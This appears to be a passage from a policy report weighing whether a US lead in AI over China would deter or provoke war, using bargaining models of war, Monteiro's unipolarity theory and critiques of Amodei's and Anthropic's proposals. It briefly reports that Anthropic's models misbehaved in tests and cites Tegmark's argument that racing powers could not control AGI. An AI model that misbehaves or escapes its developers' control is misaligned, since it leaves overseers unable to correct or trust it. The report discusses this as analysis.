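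His answer begins with nuclear weapons. States have traditionally balanced against the strongest power because they feared conquest. A state that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons can survive with fewer ships and aircraft than the leader, so it can tolerate a large gap in conventional power. He thinks unipolarity would quickly disappear in a world without nuclear weapons.

A state also needs wealth to survive in the long run. If the leader tries to hold back a rising state's economy, that state has a reason to build forces well beyond its nuclear deterrent. Monteiro therefore argues in his book that the leader must avoid "disrupting or limiting the flows of trade, investment, raw materials" and must not extend its military dominance in the rising state's region. He calls this combination defensive accommodation and recommends it to the United States, even though it would mean more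 wars against weak states.

China was Monteiro's main evidence. By 2015 its economy was larger, relative to America's, than the Soviet economy had ever been, yet it had a fairly small nuclear arsenal and could not sustain a war outside its own region. In *Competition in the Post–Cold War Era* (2014), Monteiro expected this restraint to continue for as long as the United States kept accommodating China.

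Layne thought the argument contradicted itself. If the danger of nuclear war stops China from challenging a friendly leader, it should stop China from challenging a hostile one too. He added that economic containment works slowly and often fails, so a contained state would do better to wait. Monteiro replied that containment threatens a state's survival in the long run, and that the state would only grow weaker by waiting. His reply removes the contradiction, but his argument then depends heavily on how much damage the contained state expects.

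Monteiro's condition was about trade and growth in general, so applying it to AI is an inference. Still, denying China advanced chips to preserve an AI lead appears to violate it. The violation is worse if AI transforms the economy as much as its advocates believe, because withholding chips would then do more to hold back China's growth. By Monteiro's reasoning, China would respond by arming more, and the lead would be less durable. War might also become more likely, because he allowed that it could be a rational option even between nuclear powers if containment did enough economic harm. A lead that the United States gained only through its own research and investment would not raise this problem.

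The nuclear part of Monteiro's argument could also fail. He says his theory would no longer apply if the leader could destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that the leader might then become a hegemon. An AI lead that seemed to be moving toward that capability would remove China's main reason to tolerate American preponderance.

Beckley offered the best reply, arguing that China builds up its military whether or not the United States accommodates it. China wants control of Taiwan and disputed islands, and an end to the American alliances along its coast. Economic growth satisfies none of these aims. By his figures, China's defense budget rose 170 percent in a decade when American policy was still helping its economy to grow. If he is right, the United States would get little Chinese restraint in return for giving up an advantage in AI.

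Monteiro answered that China was building forces for its own region, which does not threaten American preponderance worldwide. That defends his theory but does little to ease concern about a war over Taiwan, which would take place in that region. Beckley's evidence shows that China arms under accommodation, but not that it would arm no faster under containment. Pentagon estimates of China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, while Washington was tightening its restrictions on technology. The timing fits Monteiro's prediction, but it doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the build-up, which may also reflect earlier Chinese plans.

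## A bargaining model of when a power gap prevents war

Monteiro expects China to tolerate American preponderance only while China can keep growing and trading. If he is right, the danger of a power gap depends both on its size and on how the two sides divide the things they quarrel over. Political scientists have developed this idea in bargaining models, which treat war as a costly alternative to a deal. The models support part of Wohlforth's argument, but in them a growing lead makes war more likely under some conditions.

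### Why a deal is usually available

War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the result that fighting would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that any explanation of war between rational states must include the reason they failed to reach such a deal. Showing that a government expected to gain from war is not enough, because a bargain could have given it more.

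In his example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to a leading state and a trailing one:

- *p* is the leader's chance of winning a war.
- *q* is the leader's present share of the benefits, meaning the territory, influence, trade terms and other goods in dispute.
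- *c* is what a war would cost each side, as a fraction of everything at stake.

If the winner takes everything, war is worth p − c to the leader and 1 − p − c to the trailing side, which currently holds 1 − q. Both prefer the status quo to war when

p − c < q < p + c

A side is dissatisfied if it expects more from war than from the present terms. Only one side can be dissatisfied at a time, because q cannot be both below and above this range.

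The cost c also reflects how much a government cares about the dispute. If two states expect the same casualties, the one that wants Taiwan more has a lower c.

The model assumes that states can divide what they are disputing, which may seem wrong for something like sovereignty over Taiwan. Fearon thinks that most disputes have many parts and that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Alaska. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even if only one side can have the prize, a lottery with the same odds as a war would be better for both sides than the war. But the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand over the prize.

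### Matching benefits to power

A widening power gap has two opposite effects on the risk of war. The weaker side becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which is why Organski thought a wide gap made war less likely. But the stronger side also demands more, which the weaker side may resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, built a model to weigh these two effects. In it, two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and either can accept the other's offer, reject it or attack.

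In the model, war is least likely when power and benefits match, so that p is close to q. If a state holds a third of the territory, war is least likely when it has about a one-in-three chance of winning. Equal power is safest only when the two states also hold equal shares. Preponderance can be just as safe if the stronger state already has most of the benefits.

The end of the Cold War fits this result fairly well. As Soviet power collapsed, Moscow gave up its client states and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The United States in the 1990s therefore had both preponderant power and a large share of the benefits, and the change happened without a great-power war. A new AI lead would be different at the start, because American power would have grown while the terms between Washington and Beijing stayed the same.

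An example with invented numbers shows what might follow. The application to AI is this report's own, since neither Fearon nor Powell was writing about AI. In the example, the leader holds half the benefits (q = 0.5), war would cost each side a tenth of the total (c = 0.1), and the leader begins with a slight military edge (p = 0.55). Both sides prefer peace as long as the leader's share is between 0.45 and 0.65, so both are content with the current split.

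Now suppose that an AI lead, once the armed forces have put it to use, raises p to 0.8. War is now worth 0.7 to the leader, so it wants at least that much. The trailing side would get only 0.1 from fighting, so it would rather concede and keep 0.3. In Powell's model the satisfied side always makes this concession if it knows the other's costs of fighting. Wohlforth's claim about peace holds here, but the trailing side gives up a fifth of everything at stake to avoid war.

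If the trailing side steals the leader's models before the terms change, and p falls back to 0.55, war is worth only 0.45 to the leader. That is less than the half it already has, so the leader drops its demand, and the theft has removed a source of conflict.

The same theft has the opposite effect if the leader has already raised its share to 0.75. The trailing side then holds 0.25 but expects 0.35 from a war, so it is dissatisfied and wants the terms reversed. The same problem would arise if the leader had taken only 0.7, the least it would have accepted at its peak, because the new limit is 0.65. No terms can satisfy both sides before and after the theft, because p has fallen by more than 0.2, the width of the range. If the theft had closed only part of the gap and left p at 0.65, both sides would still have accepted terms of 0.7.

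The danger of leveling therefore depends partly on how far the terms have shifted to reflect the change in power. On this reasoning, theft does more harm to peace after a lead has lasted long enough to reshape trade rules or control of disputed territory. A lead of a few months has probably changed little that the trailing side would want back.

One objection is that the leader in this model always wants more, while some advocates of an AI lead expect democracies to use it only to defend what they have. A leader content with half at any level of strength would make no new demand, and its lead would deter attacks. But the trailing side would have to believe that the leader will stay content, and it has no reason in the model to believe this.

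### Secret strengths and hidden costs

The example never ends in war when both sides have full information. Fearon argues that one obstacle to a deal is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. A government knows better than its rival how strong it is and how willing it is to fight, but it gains from exaggerating both, so the rival cannot learn either just by asking.

Powell adds this uncertainty by making each side unsure of the other's cost of fighting. A satisfied state that faces a possible challenger then has to choose how much to offer. A bigger offer reduces the risk of war but costs more if the challenger would have settled for less, so the state usually accepts some risk. If each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of war is

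|p − q| − |p − q|²

for a mismatch of up to one half, and 25 percent for any larger mismatch. The 25 percent depends on the assumed range of costs. The finding that war is least likely when p equals q does not, as long as the states are not attracted to gambling.

The table applies both versions to the example. The middle columns use the known cost of 0.1, and the last column uses this formula.

| Situation | p | q | Range both prefer to war | Dissatisfied side | Risk if costs are uncertain |
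|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| Before the lead | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.65 | Neither | 5% |
| Lead, old terms | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70–0.90 | Leader | 21% |
| Theft before terms change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.65 | Neither | 5% |
| Lead, new terms | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70–0.90 | Neither | 5% |
| Theft after terms change | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45–0.65 | Trailing side | 16% |

These percentages are useful only for comparing the rows, not for forecasting a war between the United States and China. The comparison shows that an early theft and a late one can move the risk in opposite directions.

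The two sides may also disagree about p. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each insists on at least $80 and they cannot agree. A smaller disagreement can also prevent a deal. Suppose the leader believes its AI has raised p to 0.8, while the trailing side still believes p is 0.55. The leader will insist on at least 0.7, and the trailing side will concede at most 0.65. Secret models and conflicting estimates of China's lag make such a mismatch plausible.

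The leader could try to prove its strength, but doing so can reduce its advantage. Fearon describes the months before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when many Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state that had used AI to find a way into its rival's military networks would face the same problem, because demonstrating the method would let the rival block it.

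### When a fast shift makes war rational

Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew surer of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no "way of accommodating" Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

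The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. A rising state may promise to keep its demands modest, but under anarchy nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state therefore compares fighting now with the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States did not expect Iraq to invade America, but it did not want to bargain with a state that dominated the Gulf's oil.

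Powell states the general condition. War becomes rational, even with full information, if power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In his version of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits and the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

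Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, an increase of about 0.11 is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because Δ cannot be greater than 1.

In the AI example, peace saves each side 0.1, so the surplus is 0.2. The lead raises p by 0.25, which is more than the surplus. Before the lead arrives, the trailing side can get 0.35 from war. Afterwards, the leader will accept no less than 0.7, which leaves the trailing side at most 0.3. The trailing side therefore has a reason to fight if it sees the lead coming, although it would concede peacefully if the lead already existed.

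Speed matters because a slower transition gives the rising state more time to compensate the trailing state. Suppose both states value each year at 95 percent of the one before, and the costs of war recur every year. If holding everything at stake for the first year is worth 1, war now is worth 7.0 to the trailing state. If the lead arrives within a year, waiting is worth at most 6.7, even if the rising state gives up everything until then. If the same lead builds up evenly over five years, generous terms in the meantime can make waiting worth as much as 9.2.

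This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes for a sudden and decisive AI lead, for instance one that comes from AI systems taking over AI research. The faster the expected jump, the stronger the trailing side's reason to act before it happens, whether by war or by less drastic means such as sabotage. A lead that grows slowly and visibly leaves more time for bargaining, but it also gives the rival more time to catch up.

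The argument also applies to a leader that expects to lose its advantage. With p at 0.8 it can get 0.7 from war, but once p has fallen to 0.55 it can count on at most 0.65, so it too has a reason to fight early. If the leader discovers a theft of its models only afterwards, it may have no time to do so, unless the thief still needs months to put them to use.

Nuclear weapons weaken all these motives. If war would do each side more damage than everything in dispute is worth, neither can be dissatisfied, whatever p and q are. That supports Monteiro's argument about nuclear deterrence. It also supports his exception to it, because a lead that seemed able to disarm the other side would sharply reduce the damage the leader expected from war.

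Some concessions create a commitment problem because they change the balance of power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, both of which gave a military advantage to whoever held them. Advanced chips are similar. If China accepted tighter limits on its chip supply in return for peace, it would be weaker in the next round of bargaining and might have to concede more. This does not always lead to war, since the stronger side can demand small concessions that the other prefers to fighting, but the danger arises when a single concession would shift power a great deal.

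Powell also describes a slower route to war. A state may attack because deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. Many models leave out this cost of staying armed. An AI race that took a growing share of both economies would strengthen the motive to attack.

### Statistical evidence on power and war

Historical studies of the relationship between power and war have produced conflicting results. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, compared the frequency of war with how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers. He found an inverted U, with war most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration, whereas both realist traditions predict that war becomes steadily more or less common as concentration rises. His finding resembles Wohlforth's threshold, because a state would have to pass through those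 more dangerous intermediate levels on its way to preponderance. But Mansfield also found that the effect of inequality among the major powers depends on how many of them there are, so a pattern from a world of five or six powers may not hold for two.

Other studies compare pairs of states. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined every pair from 1816 to 1965 and tested seven characteristics that might make war more likely. When all seven were considered together, war was still less likely between states with a large power gap. But the lack of such a gap ranked only fifth in importance, behind a shared border, no alliance, no advanced economy and no democracy.

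Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, found that unequal pairs of states do look less prone to conflict, but that large and powerful states are more likely to get into conflicts. When only one state in a pair becomes stronger, the second effect can outweigh the first and raise the risk. An AI lead would be a one-sided increase in power, so the peacefulness of unequal pairs is weak evidence that creating a new inequality is safe.

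Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal power has any effect of its own on conflict. Neighboring states tended to become independent at similar times and under similar conditions, which also left them similar in strength. In data from 1816 to 2001, the link between equal power and militarized disputes disappeared once he accounted for those conditions. He also found no link between equal power and war, and credits his colleague Marc Hutchison with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions.

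Such disagreements were already common when Powell wrote. One study had even found that equality went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Powell's explanation is that most of these tests measured the distribution of power (p) but not the distribution of benefits (q). If stronger states usually also hold more of the benefits, leaving out q will distort the estimated effect of p. The criticism is good but hard to act on, because nobody has a reliable measure of how satisfied a government is with the status quo. According to Powell, if states are risk-neutral, using one existing measure amounts to assuming that benefits are split evenly in every case.

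None of this evidence can settle whether unipolarity is peaceful. Bremer's data end a quarter of a century before the Soviet collapse, and Gibler's include only about ten years after it. The unipolar era is also a single case. Studies of pairs of states have far more observations, but most of their unequal pairs are nothing like the United States and a nuclear-armed China. Gibler also finds that states' capabilities have mostly changed slowly, so we can learn little from his data about an advantage that could appear or vanish within a few months.

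Even with better data, it might be impossible to predict whether a particular lead will end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If states fight because of what they cannot know about each other, an outside observer usually cannot know it either. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

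## Proposals for a lasting democratic lead in AI

According to Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the idea that democracies should race ahead of China in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote one, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote the other. Amodei and Anthropic have since published further versions. The proposals differ in how large a lead they call for and in what they offer China, both of which affect the risk of war in the bargaining models.

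### Aschenbrenner and the entente strategy

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He expected such AI to speed up AI research, leading to vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Whoever had them first, he argued, would gain a "decisive economic and military advantage". He compared a lead of a year or two to the technological superiority with which the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

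His plan would merge the leading labs into a national project run by Washington, with enormous public funding and the support of allied democracies. The labs would also have to guard their model weights, because a rival that stole them could avoid most of the work of developing its own. Once China could see that it had lost the race, Washington would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. By Powell's reasoning, this offer would come late, because a trailing state has the strongest reason to fight before its rival gains the lead.

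Kannegieter (2024) objected in the law and national security publication Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's timeline rested on assumptions needing more scrutiny. The timeline has held up better than his political forecasts. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. But the labs had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and Washington had loosened its export controls.

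In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.

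The entente would then use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, and would share the economic and scientific benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to take the same bargain, giving up the competition in return for the benefits and to avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped that the temporary advantage might become durable and lead to an "eternal 1991". However, the entente would have to persuade a rival that is still growing, whereas the Soviet Union collapsed on its own in 1991.

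Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes that policy as a public relations victory that forced the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries, so sharing benefits can be a way of competing.

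Amodei took the name "entente" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. RAND's later *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) treats allies as a key American advantage, because they control parts of the supply chain and can open or close their markets. But in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, and say explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race.

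### Anthropic's proposals of 2026

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the most specific proposal. The company thinks the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in what their best models can do. Estimates made in 2026 put the existing lead at roughly two to eight months, so most of that lead does not exist yet.

Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent but thinks they stay close to the frontier by evading American restrictions. Some obtain smuggled chips, and others rent computing power abroad, which is possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. They also distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic proposes closing these routes, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, clarifying in law that such distillation is illegal, and promoting American AI in the rest of the world.

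The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, a model that an American lab releases that year has no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030, and the lead is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, which is in tension with the language of locking in a lead. It offers China little beyond talks on AI safety, which it expects to go best when the American advantage is large.

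A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition but gave no target in months. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, help each other approve new drugs, and pool cyberdefenses, drones and intelligence. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world.

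| Proposal | Who leads | Size of lead | Main means | Offer to those behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US national project, backed by allies | Decisive, perhaps one or two years | Merged labs, public money, strict security | A deal once China has visibly lost |
| Amodei, October 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Clear, possibly temporary | Fast expansion, chip denial, military superiority | Benefits for those who stop competing |
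| Anthropic, May 2026 | US labs, with allied suppliers | 12–24 months by 2028 | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, AI exports | Talks on AI safety |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A coalition of democracies | Not stated | Shared supply chain, chip denial, mutual defense | Membership for those who meet the standards |

### Official policy and private interests

The US government has adopted parts of this program but has not set a target for the size of the lead. Three successive administrations have restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes American AI abroad, and the White House has issued a memo on distillation by Chinese labs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI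 that can do nearly all human mental work. Mateusz notes the journalist Garrison Lovely's point that the commission cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The sharpest disagreement is over selling chips to China. Some defenders of these sales argue that America wins when the world runs on its technology. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He complained that policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because AI makes so much money. Anthropic supports exports to friendly countries, as does the administration.

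Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its products, and export promotion would help it find customers. Aschenbrenner also has a stake, since he now runs an AI investment fund. The fund holds more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University teaching material on AI policy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more generally that the industry's constant talk of imminent AGI tilts other debates about AI in the industry's favor.

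None of this makes the arguments wrong. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's, and he lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI. But the company's interest is a good reason to look for independent support for claims that rest on its own judgment, especially about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

### Decisive advantage or a margin

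In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". This is more than preponderance, and could make a state what Monteiro calls a hegemon.

Mateusz treats Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's goals as equivalent to Bostrom's. That is fair to Aschenbrenner, but Amodei's entente strategy is harder to classify. Its last stage, in which adversaries give up competing, would require at least preponderance. Its earlier stages require only an advantage, and a temporary one might be enough. In its 2028 proposal, Anthropic asks for a margin.

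Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving quickly. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right about three years, a two-year lead would also be a large advantage.

Mateusz asks what a large but indecisive lead would be good for. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. It also had an advantage over the Soviet Union in the 1950s and North Korea in the early 2000s, but did not attack either country to preserve it. Sabotage by hacking would also be difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran. Mateusz concludes that a race is pointless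 if the United States is unwilling to use the lead it wins.

That conclusion is too broad, because a lead could deter an attack without anyone using it. But it is a good objection to any plan that requires China to submit. Chinese leaders would need to believe that refusing would leave China worse off than giving in, and the American record gives them reason to doubt that.

### Four claims for a lead

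Amodei and Anthropic argue that a democratic lead would deter aggression, give more time for safety work, win good terms from Beijing, and prevent AI-backed repression. Only the deterrence claim is an argument for unipolar stability, in the sense that a wide power gap helps prevent war. The other three could be true even if it doesn't.

Anthropic says little about deterrence. In its good scenario, America's "overwhelming AI advantage" discourages aggression, but the company does not explain how. It calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing", yet the dangers it describes are mainly rushed releases, weak regulation and Chinese hacking. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, which is a premise that Wohlforth's theory needs.

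Amodei also doubts that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, which might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He gives this as a reason to keep autocracies from getting ahead. The same doubt applies equally to a Chinese arsenal facing American AI, and Monteiro says his theory would stop working in that situation.

The argument about safety is more developed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. This is sensible, but using the lead shrinks it. If American labs had a 12-month lead and used six months of it for extra testing, they would have six months left, which is about their current lead. A lead over China also does nothing to slow the race among American companies. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework for them, because without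 one they might never use the buffer.

Anthropic expects the leverage from a commanding lead to secure good terms from Beijing, including cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the bargaining model, such new terms make a later loss of the lead dangerous. A lead used only for deterrence would leave the existing terms unchanged and create less of this danger.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that chip controls may make cooperation on AI safety harder. He thinks they would harm cooperation most if governments came to rely on chips themselves to verify agreements. He says the controls might still be worth it, but their supporters should admit this drawback.

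Amodei feels most strongly about repression. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI could remove that limit because it could monitor everyone and carry out any order. He wants a predominant coalition to contain autocracies and limit such abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This goes well beyond deterrence, and a government that expects its rivals to use their lead in this way has less reason to tolerate that lead.

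It is also unclear how much repression a lead would prevent. China already uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and a model two years behind the frontier may be good enough for both. Ding thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to other countries. He compares this fear to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, except that AI is now expected to spread authoritarianism. Drexel is more worried about Chinese exports of surveillance technology, but he doubts that a technical lead would stop them. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, and Beijing still turned China's part of it into a tool of control.

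### Whether the winner could control its AI

All four claims assume that the winner of the race controls what it has built. Max Tegmark, an AI safety researcher at MIT, attacked this assumption soon after Amodei proposed the entente. He argues in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, he argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because neither side could control AGI, so both would lose as soon as either built it.

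Tegmark would instead have each country encourage "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes. Developers of AGI would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before deploying it, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He thinks that the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest. The two countries could then harmonize their rules and press others to follow.

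Amodei agrees that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and writes that his company's own models have misbehaved in tests. But he rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable or even probable. He also considers a halt to AI development unworkable, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thinks the realistic way to gain time is to slow those countries down by denying them chips.

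Amodei and Tegmark are both too sure of what China would do. When Mateusz looked at the evidence in early 2025, China's leaders seemed more interested in particular applications of AI than in a race to AGI. That weakens Amodei's claim that they would keep going if democracies stopped. It also makes it more plausible that an American race would provoke a Chinese one, as Tegmark fears, but it doesn't make that outcome virtually certain.

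A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay said the disagreement also depends on whether loss of control is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarianism. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more may accept a risky race. But the peace argument is still hard to defend against Tegmark's point. If nobody can control the most powerful systems, the state that builds them first gains no power over its rivals.

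### How fast AI changes national power

Even if the systems are controllable, a lead of a year or two would matter only if countries could quickly turn better models into power. Anthropic thinks they can, and says that a government can deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". It cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where weapons development cycles have become very short.

Ding considers this badly wrong. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, a model 18 months ahead gives its owner a small head start in a very long process, and the rival has an equivalent model before most of the benefits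 arrive.

Ding also disputes that China would be better at putting AI to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military-civil fusion uses shared technology and staff less efficiently than the American system does. His argument therefore allows for a lasting American advantage that comes from adoption rather than from holding China back. He adds that chip controls look worse over a decade or more, because China has time to build its own industry. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips long before the controls and is still far behind.

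The obvious objection to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, can help build better versions of itself. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help, and that the leader might then widen its lead over everyone else. Ding accepts that this could make AI different, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and they had to reorganize their jobs around supervising the software. An army or an economy would need far more reorganization. One reader replied that Ding had still not taken rapid self-improvement seriously.

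AI that improves itself could widen the gap between models within months, so the reader has a point about invention. Ding also has a point about adoption, because armies would still need to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and learn to trust the results. Hacking is the main exception, since it needs little besides software. After gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability just as fast. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal in cyberspace well before it altered the wider balance of power, which is what Wohlforth's argument depends on.

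Drexel doubts that the lead would last long enough in any case. He thinks China follows too closely for either side to keep a dominant advantage, and that a self-improving breakthrough that only one country could defend is unlikely. The past two years support his view that China follows closely, but they are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because a runaway lead might look like an ordinary one until shortly before it began to grow.

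### A coalition without China

Even a lead that worked as intended would not protect a coalition from some dangers. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Institute, argues that an AI-designed disease or an uncontrollable system would threaten members and non-members alike. Preventing such disasters requires inspections wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust. It also requires governments to accept the rules, which they are less likely to do if they had no part in writing them. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many of them have weak health systems and cyberdefenses.

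Ryan draws the opposite lesson from Amodei's nuclear comparison. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency included rivals as well as friends. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, the precedent Amodei chose for his coalition, led to the creation of the agency, which the Soviet Union joined. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verifying the safety of advanced AI. He also wants a body with broader membership than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

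This would be difficult. Ryan recalls that ten years of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He says this is a reason to start early, but he does not explain why Washington or Beijing would let an international body restrict its best models. His criticism is also more about shared dangers than the distribution of power. The United States could keep a large lead and still accept common safety inspections, much as it kept its nuclear arsenal while supporting the International Atomic Energy Agency.

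Amodei answers the charge of exclusion by saying that the coalition could eventually admit everyone. But to join, China would have to give up AI-powered repression, and the Communist Party relies on surveillance and censorship to stay in power. The party would probably see the offer as a demand that it change how it governs.

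## How a locked-in lead looks to the trailing side

If China's leaders turned down a place in Amodei's coalition, they could accept the American lead, try to catch up, bargain for better terms, sabotage American projects, or use force before the gap widened. Their choice would depend largely on whether they believed the United States would leave China alone once it was far ahead.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

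A leading state can frighten its rival even if it wants nothing from that rival. Theorists call this the security dilemma: with no authority above states to protect them, what one does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. A border fort, by contrast, causes a neighbor little alarm because it can't be used to invade.

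AI makes the security dilemma severe, at least in hacking. A model that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into its rival's, and nobody outside the data center can tell which it is doing. Chinese reactions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which helped Firefox's makers fix many bugs, illustrate the problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes them in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese officials at first treated the model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later, Beijing worried that American companies could build such systems, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Limiting the model's release may have been a sensible precaution, but it also kept the model from Chinese defenders.

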